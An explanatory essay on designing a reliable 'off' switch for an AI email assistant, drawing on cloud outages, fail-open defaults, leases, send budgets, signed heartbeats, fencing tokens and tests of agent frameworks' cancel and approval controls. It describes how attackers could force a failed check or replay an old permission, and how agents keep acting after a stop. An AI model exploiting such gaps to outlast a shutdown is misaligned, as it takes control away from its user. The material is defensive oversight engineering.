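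Google promised to split Service Control into separate parts that fail open, so that a broken check would no longer block requests. It also promised to spread database changes gradually and to test its error handling better.

An incident five weeks later shows the limits of carrying on without instructions. On 18 July, part of Google's network lost contact with the equipment that controls it. According to *Google Cloud MAJOR*, a copy of Google's account, the network failed open as planned, and at 7:39 a.m. engineers could see no effect on customers. At 7:50 the network's layout changed, and without its controller the network sent traffic along poor routes. Some links became congested, and customers lost data in transit.

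### Cloudflare, November and December 2025

Cloudflare passes traffic between websites and their visitors. Its Bot Management product scores each request by how likely it is that a person, not a program, sent it, and site owners can block requests with low scores. The scoring software reads a file listing the characteristics to look for, which Cloudflare replaces every few minutes to keep up with new bots.

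On 18 November, a change to database permissions caused the query that builds this file to return duplicate entries. The software normally used about 60 characteristics and had room for 200, but the new file exceeded that limit. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the newer version of its traffic software crashed and returned error pages, while the older version kept running but couldn't score requests correctly and gave them all a zero. The older version had failed open, but the zeros triggered some sites' rules for blocking bots, so those sites turned away many people as well.

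Other Cloudflare products depended on the same systems, and the fault affected them differently. Access controls logins to companies' internal programs. It failed closed for most new logins, refusing them, but held the last value for people who were already logged in and let them continue. Email Security failed open, so it kept delivering mail after losing one of its sources of information about senders, but it caught spam less accurately.

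Many customers also couldn't log in to the dashboard to change their settings, because the login page relied on another product that was down. Cloudflare's own staff had trouble reaching their repair tools for a similar reason. If Mira's "off" button needed the same server as the assistant's lookup, a single outage could stop her from using the button and stop the assistant from reading her setting.

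The December outage started when Cloudflare engineers used a kill switch to disable the rules of an internal testing tool. The tool couldn't handle a change they were making to protect customers against a newly discovered flaw in React, a popular set of tools for building websites. Cloudflare had used the kill switch many times before, but never on a rule of this type. The software skipped the rule correctly, but a bug that had gone unnoticed for years made it look for the results the rule would have produced. It found none and returned an error. Cloudflare (2025) says the fault affected 28% of its web traffic for about 25 minutes.

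That day, Cloudflare promised to replace what it called "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic". Two weeks later, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) set out what should have happened in November. The scoring software should have rejected the oversized file and used tested defaults. If the software failed anyway, the rest of the network should have let the traffic through.

Cloudflare (2026) announced in May that it had finished the work. Its systems now use the last good configuration where they can, a policy it calls "fail stale". If there isn't one, they fail open or closed as engineers have decided for each case; Bot Management, for example, fails open. Cloudflare also built backup ways for staff to access 18 important services, and more than 200 people practised using them in April.

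Cloudflare now rolls out most of its own configuration changes gradually, with automatic checks along the way. They used to reach the whole network in seconds. Gradual rollout guards against a bad file but would be a slow way to deliver an "off". Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) argues that engineers trade one risk for another and don't eliminate either. The makers of Mira's assistant could roll out new software slowly and still deliver each user's setting immediately if they keep the two systems separate.

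### What the companies gain by failing open

Google and Cloudflare both handle enormous numbers of requests, most of them legitimate. If Google can't check quotas for an hour, letting requests through may allow some customers to exceed their computing limits, while rejecting every request stops all of its customers' services. Cloudflare faces a similar choice with bot scores. If one request in 20 comes from a bot that a site wants to block, failing closed turns away 19 visitors for every bot it stops, and most of the bots would have done little damage.

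By that count, Mira's assistant has an even better case for failing open, since she is very unlikely to have turned it off in any particular two minutes, but its error could do much more harm. A bot that reads a few extra pages does a site owner almost no harm, so C is small compared with B. An email that Mira had forbidden could end her negotiation. Cloudflare's policy of using the last good configuration therefore applies to Mira's assistant only for a limited time, and its policy of letting traffic pass when there is no old configuration doesn't apply at all.

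A bot file also loses accuracy gradually, so a week-old one still works for most bots, while a week-old "on" is either completely right or completely wrong.

Google didn't distinguish between quotas and permissions in its promise, though Service Control checks both. Letting a customer exceed a quota wastes some capacity, but answering a caller who has no permission could expose someone's data. Mira's switch is a permission. Her assistant may also have a quota, perhaps a monthly limit on messages, and it could reasonably fail open on the quota while failing closed on the switch.

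### Systems that let the operator choose

Some widely used programs let whoever installs them choose whether they fail open or fail closed. They still need a default for people who never choose, and their designers have picked different ones.

Kubernetes runs programs across large groups of machines. An operator can have it consult an outside checker, called an admission webhook, before it accepts a change such as starting a new program. The `failurePolicy` setting determines what happens if the checker doesn't respond in time (ten seconds by default). "Fail" rejects the change and "Ignore" lets it through. The current version of the interface defaults to "Fail", but the trial version before it defaulted to "Ignore". A team that moved its configuration from the trial version to the current one without setting `failurePolicy` would have gone from failing open to failing closed.

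Failing closed can also prevent Kubernetes from recovering after a crash. If the checker runs on the machines it guards and all its copies crash, Kubernetes may be unable to start a new copy because no checker is left to approve it. The documentation advises operators to exempt the checker from its own rules.

Envoy is a program that passes requests between other programs. Its external authorization filter uses a separate service to decide whether to allow each request. If that service fails, Envoy by default refuses the request with the code for "forbidden". This looks the same to the caller as a real refusal unless the operator picks a different code. An operator who prefers to fail open can have Envoy add a note to each unchecked request, so that the receiving program can identify it.

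Envoy has a separate filter that limits how many requests a caller may send, and it fails open by default. Envoy's designers evidently made the distinction between permissions and quotas that Google's promise left unclear.

The mail server Postfix can pass incoming messages to a filter, known as a milter, that checks for spam or viruses. If the filter breaks, Postfix by default returns a temporary error instead of accepting the message or permanently rejecting it. The sending server then keeps the message and tries again later. If that server also runs Postfix with default settings, it retries at intervals that lengthen from about five minutes to a little over an hour, and returns the message to its author if it is still undelivered after five days.

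| Check | Setting | Shipped default | Effect of a failed check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes admission webhook | `failurePolicy` | `Fail` | Rejects the change |
| Envoy external authorization | `failure_mode_allow` | `false` | Refuses the request |
| Envoy rate limit | `failure_mode_deny` | `false` | Lets the request through |
| Postfix mail filter | `milter_default_action` | `tempfail` | Asks the sender to retry |

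Both Envoy settings default to "false", but the effects are opposite because one setting is named for allowing and the other for denying. Feature flags can mislead programmers in the same way.

Postfix can easily defer messages because every proper mail server already has a queue and recognizes temporary errors. Mira's assistant would need its own queue and, for most replies, a much shorter limit than the five days Postfix allows by default. It also shouldn't copy Postfix's default of not notifying the author of a delay until the server gives up.

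### Who bears the error, and who can cause it

The right default depends on who suffers from each mistake, whether anyone can repair it, and whether an attacker can make the lookup fail.

| Check | Who suffers if it wrongly allows | Who suffers if it wrongly refuses | Can anyone repair a wrong "allow"? | Can an attacker cause the failed lookup? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser's certificate check | The visitor | The visitor and the site | Rarely, once a password is stolen | Yes, usually the one with the stolen key |
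| Google's quota check | Google and customers sharing its capacity | Customers and their users | Mostly | Possibly, but a blank policy caused this one |
| Cloudflare's bot score | The site owner | Visitors and the site owner | Mostly | Possibly, but an oversized file caused this one |
| Envoy's authorization check | The owner of the data | The caller | Not if data leaks | Yes, by overloading the service |
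| Postfix's mail filter | The recipient | Sender and recipient, through delay | Often, by deleting the message | Yes, by overloading the filter |
| Mira's switch | Mira, and sometimes the recipient | Mira and her client | Rarely | Sometimes |

Langley's argument can be used to fill in the last column for Mira. A check that fails open is useless against an attack that already requires the power to block the lookup, but it still helps if the attacker would need some further ability to do that. A swindler who writes to Mira's assistant from far away normally can't cut its connection to the server, just as someone who emails a malicious program normally can't cut the recipient's connection. Someone who controls the assistant's network can both send it messages and cut its connection.

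The distant swindler may still be able to make the check fail indirectly, however. Suppose the assistant looks up the switch once for every reply, and the server refuses further lookups after a few hundred in an hour. The swindler could send several hundred emails to use up the allowance, and an assistant that fails open would then answer the rest. If each lookup also sends the whole email to an outside service, a huge or oddly formatted email might crash the check or make it time out. To guard against these attacks, the company can limit how many replies one correspondent may trigger and include only Mira's account number in the lookup, so that a stranger has nothing to tamper with.

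As with stapled answers, an attacker could also record an "on" and replay it after Mira has turned the assistant off. The old answer would still have a valid signature, so the server has to sign the time of the reading too for the assistant's age check to catch the replay.

If a system fails closed, an attacker can overwhelm one server and silence everything that depends on it, as Langley feared would happen with the certificate authorities. Trusting an old "on" for a limited time makes this attack harder, and also makes it harder to keep an agent running by blocking the server. If Mira's limit is an hour, someone who wants to silence her assistant must keep the server out of reach for about an hour before the first reply stops. Someone who wants it to keep writing against her wishes must start blocking the server before the assistant reads her "off", and gains an hour at most.

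## Permission that runs out unless it is renewed

So far, the limit on trusting an old "on" has been a rule in the assistant's own code. A lease puts the limit into the permission itself. Instead of "on", the server returns "on until 3:05", and the assistant has to stop at 3:05 unless it gets an extension first. If Mira turns the assistant off and the off signal never reaches it, it can keep sending messages only until the lease ends. Let's Encrypt's six-day certificates use the same idea with a much longer term.

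### Grant, renewal and expiry

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the method for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. In its example, a workstation takes a ten-second lease on a typesetting program. If someone opens the program again five seconds later, the workstation uses its own copy without contacting the server. After ten seconds it has to contact the server again. When someone installs a new version, the server delays the change until every leaseholder has approved it or reached the end of its lease. A workstation that has crashed can therefore delay the change by ten seconds at most.

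Suppose Mira's assistant gets a five-minute lease at 3:00 and asks for a new one every 100 seconds. Mira taps "off" at 3:02. The server immediately sends the assistant a notice and refuses further renewals. If the connection has just broken, the assistant receives neither the notice nor the refusal. But its last renewal was at 3:01:40, so its lease expires at 3:06:40 and it stops anyway.

Mira's server should record her "off" immediately, unlike Gray and Cheriton's server, which waits. It can still use their reasoning to show her an accurate status. Her phone can show "stopping, by 3:07 at the latest" and change to "off" when the lease has ended, even if the assistant never replies.

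A server that crashes may lose its record of the leases it has granted. In Gray and Cheriton's simplest remedy, the server saves only the longest term it has ever granted and, after a restart, waits that long before changing anything. Mira's server would wait five minutes before showing her that the assistant had stopped. An assistant that restarts without a saved lease queues its replies, as it would without a saved reading.

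Leases don't have to delay an "off" that gets through. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes a Google service that other programs use to coordinate their work. Each program almost always has a renewal request waiting at the server. The server normally holds the request until the old lease has nearly ended and then grants another 12 seconds, but if it has a message for the program, it replies immediately. Mira's "off" could be sent in such a reply, and if the reply got lost, the agent's permission would still end when the lease expired.

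When a lease ends, the assistant should lose only its permission to send. It keeps its account and queue, so a new lease is enough to restart it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) favours this combination of a lasting identity and narrow, short-lived authority.

### Clocks that disagree

The server and the assistant must agree closely enough on when five minutes have passed. Gray and Cheriton have the holder treat its lease as shorter than the server does:

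usable time = lease length − delivery time − allowance for clock error

If the grant of a 300-second lease takes one second to arrive and the clocks may differ by two seconds, the assistant should stop after 297 seconds. In that case, a lease shorter than three seconds would end before the assistant could use it.

Clock errors are dangerous in only one direction. If the server's clock runs fast or the assistant's runs slow, the server may report to Mira that the lease has ended while the assistant is still sending. If the errors are reversed, the assistant stops a little early and renews more often than necessary.

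Gray and Cheriton add that the two clocks need not show the same time, as long as neither drifts by more than a known amount. The server can then grant a lease for "300 seconds" instead of "until 3:05". An ordinary quartz clock drifts by about 1.7 seconds a day, or six thousandths of a second in five minutes, whereas the times shown on two machines can easily be minutes apart. As with the age of a reading, the assistant should start counting when it sends its request. This doesn't help if a program pauses just after checking its lease and resumes after the lease has ended.

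### How many wrong sends get through

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) calculates how many operations an agent can carry out after its permission is withdrawn. With a lease, the maximum is the agent's rate multiplied by the length of the lease. At six replies a minute on a five-minute lease, Mira's assistant could send up to 30 replies after its permission is withdrawn.

The alternative is a send budget, the number of messages the agent may send before it has to renew its permission. With a budget of n, at most n messages can go out after the withdrawal. If the assistant has used k of its n sends when Mira turns it off, it has n − k left. To send more, it has to contact the server, which refuses. A budget of five therefore allows at most five wrong sends, however fast the assistant is.

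Parakhin compared four methods in a simulation:

| Method | Most operations after withdrawal | Simulated result | Mira's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease | Rate × lease length | 6,000 | 30 with a five-minute lease |
| Checks on use | Rate × (network delay + time between checks) | 2,400 | About 3 with a check every 30 seconds |
| Immediate broadcast | Rate × network delay | 500 | 1 at most with a one-second delay |
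| Budget | n | 50 | 5 with a budget of five |

The results follow directly from the settings. One simulated agent performed 100 operations in each unit of time, its lease lasted 60 units and its budget was 50. All ten runs gave the same result because nothing in this scenario was random. They show that the program applied the formulas, but give no evidence about how real agents behave. The figure for checks on use assumes a network delay of one unit, but the scenario lists a delay of five, which would have given 2,800.

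The table makes broadcasting look much better than a lease because the simulation had no broken connections. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the gateways that never received the notice let through every call. If a broadcast doesn't arrive, nothing limits what the agent sends after the switch is turned off. The same is true of checks on use if the agent carries on after a failed check. The limits for the lease and the budget still hold, because the agent needs no message to stop. A sensible design broadcasts the "off" for speed and adds a lease or a budget in case the broadcast fails.

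Budgets are less effective for slow agents. In a second scenario, ten agents in a chain of delegation each acted about half the time. A budget of 60 allowed 32 unauthorised operations on average, compared with 30 under a lease and 15 with broadcasting.

A budget alone also never expires. At 300 replies a day, a budget of five lasts about 24 minutes on average, but it could last all night when little mail arrives, so the assistant could send a reply at dawn on the previous evening's permission. A permission for "five replies or five minutes, whichever ends first" avoids this. It allows up to five wrong sends at the busiest time and usually one or two at the ordinary pace.

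Smaller budgets require more frequent renewals. With a budget of n operations, one operation in n needs a renewal, so a budget of 50 requires renewals for 2% of operations and a budget of five for 20%. That could slow down an agent making thousands of calls a second, but an email can easily be delayed by a fraction of a second while the agent renews its permission.

The limit of n applies to each permission separately. If Mira's assistant runs as three copies with a limit of five sends each, they can send 15 wrong emails between them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes the same mistake with purchases. An agent with permission to buy one item passes the job to two others, each of which is allowed to buy one. The survey proposes a single shared total. Whichever of the two agents acts first reserves the purchase before making it, which leaves none for the other. Mira's three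 copies would likewise share one limit of five, tracked at the server. They should count a send that timed out toward that limit, since the email may have gone out.

Parakhin acknowledges that a budget limits the number of operations but not the damage they do, and that a compromised agent could choose the most harmful ones. Even without an attacker, five routine replies may do no harm, while a single offer may end Mira's negotiation.

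### Heartbeats that the receiving service can check

A lease that the assistant enforces on itself fails if the assistant has a bug, such as the crashing hook in CrewAI. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) moves the check to the service that receives the agent's requests. The design is for parent agents that start many sub-agents. When people shut down the parent, its sub-agents may still hold login tokens that last another hour.

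About every ten seconds, the parent signs a heartbeat and sends it to its sub-agents. The heartbeat is a message of about 168 bytes that contains a number for the current time interval. When a sub-agent makes a request, it attaches the latest heartbeat and adds its own signature. The receiving service checks both signatures, checks that the sub-agent belongs to that parent, and compares the interval number with its own clock. It refuses the request if the heartbeat is too old.

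The service already holds a copy of the parent's public key, so it doesn't need to contact the parent or any central server. This resembles stapling on websites, except that a heartbeat lasts seconds and a stapled answer lasted days. When someone shuts down the parent, the heartbeats stop and the last one expires, so no stop message has to reach anyone.

Deochake proves a limit on how long a sub-agent can keep working after its parent stops:

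W ≤ M + h + ε

Here M is the greatest age at which the service accepts a heartbeat, h is the time between heartbeats and ε is the largest difference between the clocks. With heartbeats every ten seconds and a maximum age of 30 seconds, the worst case is 40 seconds plus any clock error. The extra ten seconds come from the service counting whole intervals. A heartbeat signed at 3:00:00 is accepted in its own interval and the next three, so it works until 3:00:40. Deochake measured 39.2 seconds with these settings. With heartbeats every two seconds, the measured time was 7.8 seconds against a limit of eight.

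The length of the window depends on the service's clock, as it does with a lease. When Deochake set the clock 30 seconds slow, the longest window grew to 70 seconds. A fast clock makes heartbeats look older, which shortens the window and eventually blocks agents that still have permission.

Deochake also tested the system on agents running GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Five workers made tool calls continuously until Deochake killed their parent. With ordinary hour-long tokens, they made 175 more calls in the next 44.7 seconds and could have continued for most of an hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds and then stopped, within the 20-second limit for the settings used. The workers made about four calls a second in both cases, so heartbeats reduced the number of calls only by stopping the workers sooner. In another test, killing the agent at the top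 of a four-level group of 49 stopped the other 48 within 16 seconds. Checking heartbeats added 0.71% to the time the agents spent on five tasks.

Deochake's headline figure of a 90-fold improvement comes from dividing a token's one-hour lifetime by 40 seconds. Compared with the five-minute lease in Mira's example, the improvement would be 7.5-fold.

For Mira, the server that stores her switch would sign the heartbeats while the switch is on. A gateway would check them, and only the gateway would hold the password to her mail account. At six replies a minute, a 40-second window allows four wrong sends, and a faulty assistant couldn't get around the limit because it could send only through the gateway. The server would need to sign a separate heartbeat for each user. In Deochake's design, one heartbeat serves all of a parent's sub-agents. The parent can cut off a single sub-agent by not sending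 it heartbeats, but nothing in the heartbeat prevents it from using another sub-agent's copy.

### The price in wrong silences

If too many heartbeats go missing, the service also refuses agents that still have permission. Deochake simulated 100 sub-agents over 100 intervals, with a heartbeat every ten seconds and a maximum age of 30 seconds. With these settings, the service should refuse a sub-agent only after it has missed four heartbeats in a row.

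| Heartbeats lost | Requests wrongly refused |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 0.07% |
| 10% | 0.15% |
| 20% | 0.39% |
| 30% | 1.24% |

These rates are low, but at small losses they are higher than four misses in a row can explain. At 10% loss, four misses in a row should happen in about 0.01% of tries, but the simulated rate was 0.15%. At 1% loss, the service wrongly refused some requests even though no sub-agent missed two heartbeats in a row. The most likely cause is that a sub-agent that misses its first heartbeat at the start of the run has no earlier one to use. At 10% loss, about ten of the 100 sub-agents would miss their first heartbeat, which would account for most of the 0.15%. If this is the cause, an assistant is much more likely to stay silent wrongly just after a restart than after it has been running for a while.

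Deochake proposes three ways to reduce false refusals:

- The parent can sign heartbeats for future intervals and hand them out early. Three in advance cut the rate at 10% loss from 0.15% to 0.01%.
- The service can accept older heartbeats for an agreed grace period, which lengthens W by the same amount.
- The parent can send each heartbeat by two routes. At 10% loss on each, this also brought the rate down to 0.01%.

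Deochake says these measures don't weaken safety, but the first two delay the stop. A sub-agent that already holds the next three heartbeats can keep running for up to 70 seconds after its parent stops, unless the services receive a new key over the network. The second route adds no delay, but it helps only if the two routes fail independently.

#### When losses come together

The same calculation looks reassuring for Mira's lease. Her assistant tries to renew the five-minute lease every 100 seconds, so each lease spans three attempts. If the network loses each attempt independently with probability 0.05, the chance of losing all three is 0.05³, or 0.000125. With 864 attempts a day, a false expiry would occur about once every ten days and last 100 seconds, until the next attempt. The assistant would be silent for an average of about ten seconds a day.

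Real losses cluster, because a broken server stays broken for a while. The chance of losing three in a row is then 0.05 multiplied twice by the chance that one loss follows another:

| Chance that the next attempt fails after a failure | Chance of losing three in a row | Compared with independent losses |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 0.0125% | Same |
| 50% | 1.25% | 100 times |
| 90% | 4.05% | 324 times |

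The average loss is 5% in every row. If a day's 5% came as a single outage, it would last 72 minutes. Mira's lease would run out within the first five minutes, and her assistant would be silent for at least 67 minutes instead of ten seconds.

The difference is greater still for the company that runs the assistants. If it has 10,000 users and losses are independent, about one assistant is wrongly silent at any moment. If the server that grants the leases fails, all 10,000 fall silent within five minutes. Deochake's test with 49 agents stopped the whole group on purpose, but an accidental crash of the top agent would have stopped it the same way.

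Deochake also simulated a network in which agents passed heartbeats on to one another. When each agent forwarded them to three others, about 11% of the agents had no route to the parent. The service wrongly refused 10.8% of requests, and reducing message loss did not lower that rate. Forwarding to five others connected every agent, and the false refusals disappeared.

#### Two failures at Amazon

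Amazon's cloud business has had large failures of this kind. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes a system that holds a lease on each physical server it manages and renews each lease every few minutes. The renewals depended on a database called DynamoDB, which became unreachable shortly before midnight on 19 October 2025. Over the next two and a half hours, leases across the affected region ran out. Customers' existing virtual machines kept running, but a server without a lease couldn't start new ones.

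When the database recovered at 2:25 a.m., so many servers needed new leases that each attempt timed out before the system could finish it, and every timeout added another attempt to the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this. They limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system. Every server had a lease again by 5:28 a.m., but restoring the leases had taken longer than the outage that ended them.

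AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes how healthy servers also lost their permission in September 2015. DynamoDB's storage servers had to confirm regularly with a central service which data they were responsible for, and they stopped accepting customers' requests if the answer took too long. After a brief network fault, many servers sent renewal requests at the same time. The answers had also grown much longer over the preceding months, so the central service fell behind. Servers that the fault hadn't touched then failed their routine renewals and stopped accepting requests too. About 55% of customers' requests failed. Retries kept the central service so busy that engineers couldn't add capacity until they paused the renewal requests.

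AWS responded by adding capacity, making servers send requests less often and allowing more time for each response. It also planned to split the central service into parts that each served only some of the servers. The company behind Mira's assistant could divide its users the same way, so that a failure would silence the assistant for only some of them.

#### What to do when a lease runs out

An agent can keep sending through a short fault if its permission lasts longer than the fault. Burrows counted 61 outages of Google's service in a combined 700 days of operation at several installations, and 52 of them lasted less than 30 seconds. Mira's assistant renews its lease with at least 200 seconds left, so the lease would outlast any of those 52 outages, and also a two-minute one. A budget of five replies gives less protection, because at six replies a minute it runs out within 50 seconds.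 A two-minute outage would then hold back at least seven of the 12 replies. A one-hour lease would cover much longer faults but could allow up to 360 wrong sends.

The Google service also has a grace period, but unlike Deochake's, it doesn't extend the permission. When a program's lease runs out, the program stops using its saved data and holds all its requests for up to 45 seconds while it tries to reach the server. If it succeeds, it continues as normal. If not, it reports an error. Mira's assistant should use Google's approach, but hold its replies for longer than 45 seconds.

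Extending everyone's lease when all the assistants lose contact at once would break a promise to users like Mira, if her phone has shown her that the assistant will stop by 3:07. The argument for extending is that so many users are unlikely to have turned their assistants off together, but one faulty update could both cut off contact and lead them to do so. Kubernetes follows a similar rule for the machines it manages, which send it regular heartbeats. According to Kubernetes' *Nodes*, it normally begins removing programs from a machine about five minutes after marking it unreachable, but if every machine goes silent, it treats this as a connection failure and removes nothing. That is sensible when leaving programs alone does little harm.

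### Trading orders that cancel themselves

Many financial exchanges have long offered "cancel on disconnect", which withdraws a client's open orders when its connection drops or its timer runs out. An open order is a standing offer to buy or sell at a set price. Without this protection, if the client's connection drops and the market moves, other people can still accept the old price.

Cboe's US stock exchanges cancel all of a member's open orders after two heartbeat intervals without a message, under the rule *Automatic Cancel on Disconnect or Malfunction*. Members choose an interval of at least five seconds, so the shortest delay is ten seconds. Cboe recommends the five-second interval only for members whose connections are fast and reliable enough. Moscow Exchange uses a ten-second interval and treats a client as inactive after 20 seconds.

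Under CME Group's *Cancel on Disconnect*, the exchange sends a test message after an interval with no message from the client, and any reply keeps the client's orders in place. If nothing arrives by the end of the next interval, the exchange closes the connection and cancels the orders. An orderly logout doesn't trigger cancellation, because the client has chosen to leave its orders in place. If an order has already gone through, the exchange rejects the cancellation as too late.

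Delays add up when several timers run one after another. At Borsa Istanbul (2022), the part of the system facing the client takes 45 to 49 seconds to detect a lost connection, and the part that matches orders then waits another 40 to 47, for a total of 85 to 96 seconds. Mira could face a similar delay if her assistant got its lease from a relay that itself held a five-minute lease. If the relay granted a full five minutes just before its own lease ended, it would extend the worst-case delay to ten minutes. The relay should instead pass on the server's original end time.

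Exchanges and trading firms differ on whether to cancel orders by default when a client disconnects. CME Group turns the feature on for new client IDs. Deribit leaves it off unless the client asks for it, for a single order or a whole session, according to its *Cancel On Disconnect*. Unlike Cboe, the trading software company CQG leaves orders in place when a connection breaks, according to its *FIX Session*.

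Cancelling a trader's orders when contact is lost can also cause losses. A stop-loss order sells a holding if its price falls to a set level, and a trader who has lost contact may especially need that protection. In the industry forum discussion *Behavior on Abnormal Disconnect*, Prewett lists stop-loss orders among those that a trader probably wouldn't want the exchange to cancel, and argues for a separate setting on each order. CME Group exempts orders that the client has marked to stay open until cancelled or until a given date. A clinic's appointment reminders might deserve a similar exemption if the clinic chose it in advance.

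The exchanges' method also covers messages that the assistant has already handed over. Suppose the assistant writes ten emails on Monday evening and schedules them with the mail service for nine the next morning. If its lease runs out overnight, the emails will still go out, because the mail service now holds them. To stop them, the mail service would have to cancel scheduled emails when the assistant's heartbeats stop, as an exchange cancels open orders.

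## Checking the switch at the moment of sending

The ten emails that Mira's assistant scheduled on Monday evening would go out at nine because nothing checks her permission again overnight. The same thing can happen within minutes if the assistant reads the switch correctly but Mira turns it off before the message leaves.

The risk depends on the time between the assistant's last check of the switch and the commit point, after which it cannot take the message back. For email, the commit point is normally when the assistant hands the message to a mail server for delivery.

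### One reply from draft to delivery

Suppose the assistant reads "on" at 3:00:00 and starts drafting a reply to a client. It finishes 20 seconds later and puts the reply in its outgoing queue. At 3:00:50 it connects to the mail server, which is busy and returns a temporary error. The assistant tries again five minutes later, and the server accepts the reply at 3:05:51. Mira turned the assistant off at 3:02, so the reply is a wrong send, even though the assistant's only reading of the switch was correct.

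An assistant that checks the switch only before drafting will still send every reply that passed the check before Mira tapped "off". At six replies a minute, a gap of 50 seconds between check and handover results in five wrong sends, and a gap of five minutes and 50 seconds results in 35.

| Step | Time | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Start drafting | 3:00:00 | Read the switch |
| Join the queue | 3:00:20 | Give the reply an identifier and an expiry time, and record the version number of Mira's setting |
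| Leave the queue | 3:00:50 | Read the switch again and check the expiry time |
| Retry | 3:05:50 | Repeat both checks, and find out whether the earlier attempt got through |
| Hand over | 3:05:51 | Check the permission one last time |

Only the check just before the handover keeps the number of wrong sends low. It has to be a new lookup, because the result of the previous poll may be 30 seconds old or more. The earlier checks save the assistant from working on replies it can't send.

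In the standard protocol for sending email, the assistant transmits the text, then a line containing a single full stop. The server takes responsibility for the message when it accepts that line. The assistant should therefore make its last check of the switch after uploading the text and any attachments, which can take many seconds, and before sending the full stop.

### Moving the commit point

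Some mail programs delay the commit point so that people can change their minds. Google introduced Gmail's "Undo Send" as an experiment in 2009 and made it an official feature in 2015 (Kokalitcheva, 2015, *Gmail now officially lets you 'Undo Send' those really embarrassing e-mails*). Users can choose a cancellation period of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds (Google, *Send or unsend Gmail messages*). Gmail displays "Message sent" during this period, although the user can still cancel. After the period ends, the email cannot be recalled (University of Michigan, *Recall an Email with Undo Send*).

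An assistant that sends its mail directly to a server has no such delay, but its makers could add one. With a 30-second hold and six replies a minute, about three replies would be waiting at any time. Mira could look at them and stop any she disliked.

The assistant would have to check the switch when the hold ends. If it checked only at the start, the hold would add 30 seconds to the gap and cause three more wrong sends each time Mira turned the assistant off. Her tap would also have to reach the assistant before the hold ends. In the earlier example with a cache and polling, it could take 93 seconds, and by then the reply she wanted to stop would have been sent.

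### A program that pauses after its last check

Some time passes between the last check and the handover, however late the check is. This gap is usually a few thousandths of a second, but it can be much longer because computers sometimes pause programs without warning.

Kleppmann (2016) described the problem in a critique of Redlock, a method for granting leases with the Redis database. Programs written in many languages pause periodically to clear unused memory. These pauses are normally short, but some have lasted several minutes. A program may also have to wait for a slow disk or for other programs using the same processor. Redlock's author published a rebuttal to the critique, but a program can pause under any kind of lease.

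Suppose Mira's lease ends at 3:06:40. The assistant checks it at 3:06:39, finds it valid, and then pauses for two minutes. When it resumes, it runs the next line of code, which sends the reply. By then her phone has shown "off" for almost two minutes. Another check just before that line would not help, because the pause could come after that check too. Kleppmann notes that HBase, a widely used database, once had this bug.

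The network can cause the same delay even if the program never pauses. In an incident at GitHub, a site where programmers store code, the network delayed data for about 90 seconds. With a delay that long, a message the assistant sent before its lease ended could arrive well after the lease was over.

Kleppmann's remedy is for the receiving service to check a number called a fencing token. The service that grants leases gives each new lease a higher number than the last. In his example, one program gets a lease with number 33, pauses, and loses the lease. Another program gets number 34 and writes to a shared file. When the first program resumes and tries to write with number 33, the storage service rejects the request because it has already processed a write with number 34. etcd, an open-source system that programs use to share settings and locks, includes a small demonstration of both the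 fault and the remedy.

The storage service could reject 33 as out of date because it had received a request numbered 34. When Mira turns her assistant off, no request numbered 34 follows, because nothing new is being sent. Her server must instead send the receiving service an instruction to reject anything numbered below 34.

Ordinary mail servers don't check such numbers, so a gateway between the assistant and the mail server would have to do it. The gateway should handle replies and changes to the switch one at a time, so that each reply clearly comes before or after the "off". It also needs its own lease in case the "off" never reaches it, as happened to the gateways in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

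Checking the number can stop a message that checking only the switch would let through. Suppose a reply joins the queue, and Mira then turns the assistant off, writes to the client herself, and turns the assistant on again. The switch is on when the reply leaves the queue, but the gateway rejects the reply because it still carries the old number.

### What a stop should guarantee

Many developers leave the job of stopping an agent to the framework they built it with. Frameworks commonly offer a pause for human approval, a cancel command and a time limit. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether these controls stop an agent's actions. Khan identified four guarantees that a user would reasonably expect:

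- While a person is deciding whether to approve an action, no action that needs approval takes place.
- An action that the person rejects never takes place.
- When a paused job resumes, each action takes place at most once.
- Once the framework has reported that a job is cancelled or out of time, the job takes no further action.

No framework formally specifies all these guarantees. Khan inferred them from the names of the controls and the frameworks' documentation. LangGraph's documentation, for example, describes pausing a whole workflow, not just one branch.

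The tests covered LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework (the successor to AutoGen and Semantic Kernel), OpenAI's Agents SDK and CrewAI. Khan first decided what would count as a violation, then wrote small workflows from ordinary functions and recorded each action at its commit point. Because the tests didn't use a language model, any violation came from the framework and not from a model's choices.

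| Test | Violation | No violation |
|---|---|---|
| A parallel action runs during an approval pause | Both LangGraph versions, LlamaIndex, Microsoft, OpenAI | None |
| An action runs twice after a pause | Both LangGraph versions | LlamaIndex, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| An action finishes after a reported cancellation | All six | None |
| An action finishes after a reported timeout | Both LangGraph versions, Microsoft | LlamaIndex, OpenAI, CrewAI |

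CrewAI is missing from the first row because it collects human feedback only after a tool has run. Khan didn't test CrewAI for repeated actions.

#### Actions that finish after a stop

Whether cancelling a tool stopped it depended on how the developer had written it. In the five Python frameworks, a tool running on a separate thread (a part of the program that runs alongside the rest) kept running after the framework reported the cancellation. Tools written so that Python could interrupt them stopped properly in the three frameworks where Khan tried them. In the JavaScript version of LangGraph, even tools written to be interruptible kept running. The same cancel button could therefore stop an email in one developer's version of an assistant but not in another's.

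OpenAI's framework did not allow a time limit on a tool that it couldn't interrupt. CrewAI passed the strict test only because it waited for the late action to finish before reporting the timeout, so a ten-second limit set to prevent a late email would not stop the email from being sent.

#### Actions that run during an approval pause

Suppose Mira's assistant is about to send an offer to a client and a copy to the client's lawyer. It sends both in the same step, on separate branches, but only the branch with the offer has a pause for approval. The framework pauses that branch and lets the other continue, so the lawyer already has a copy by the time Mira rejects the offer.

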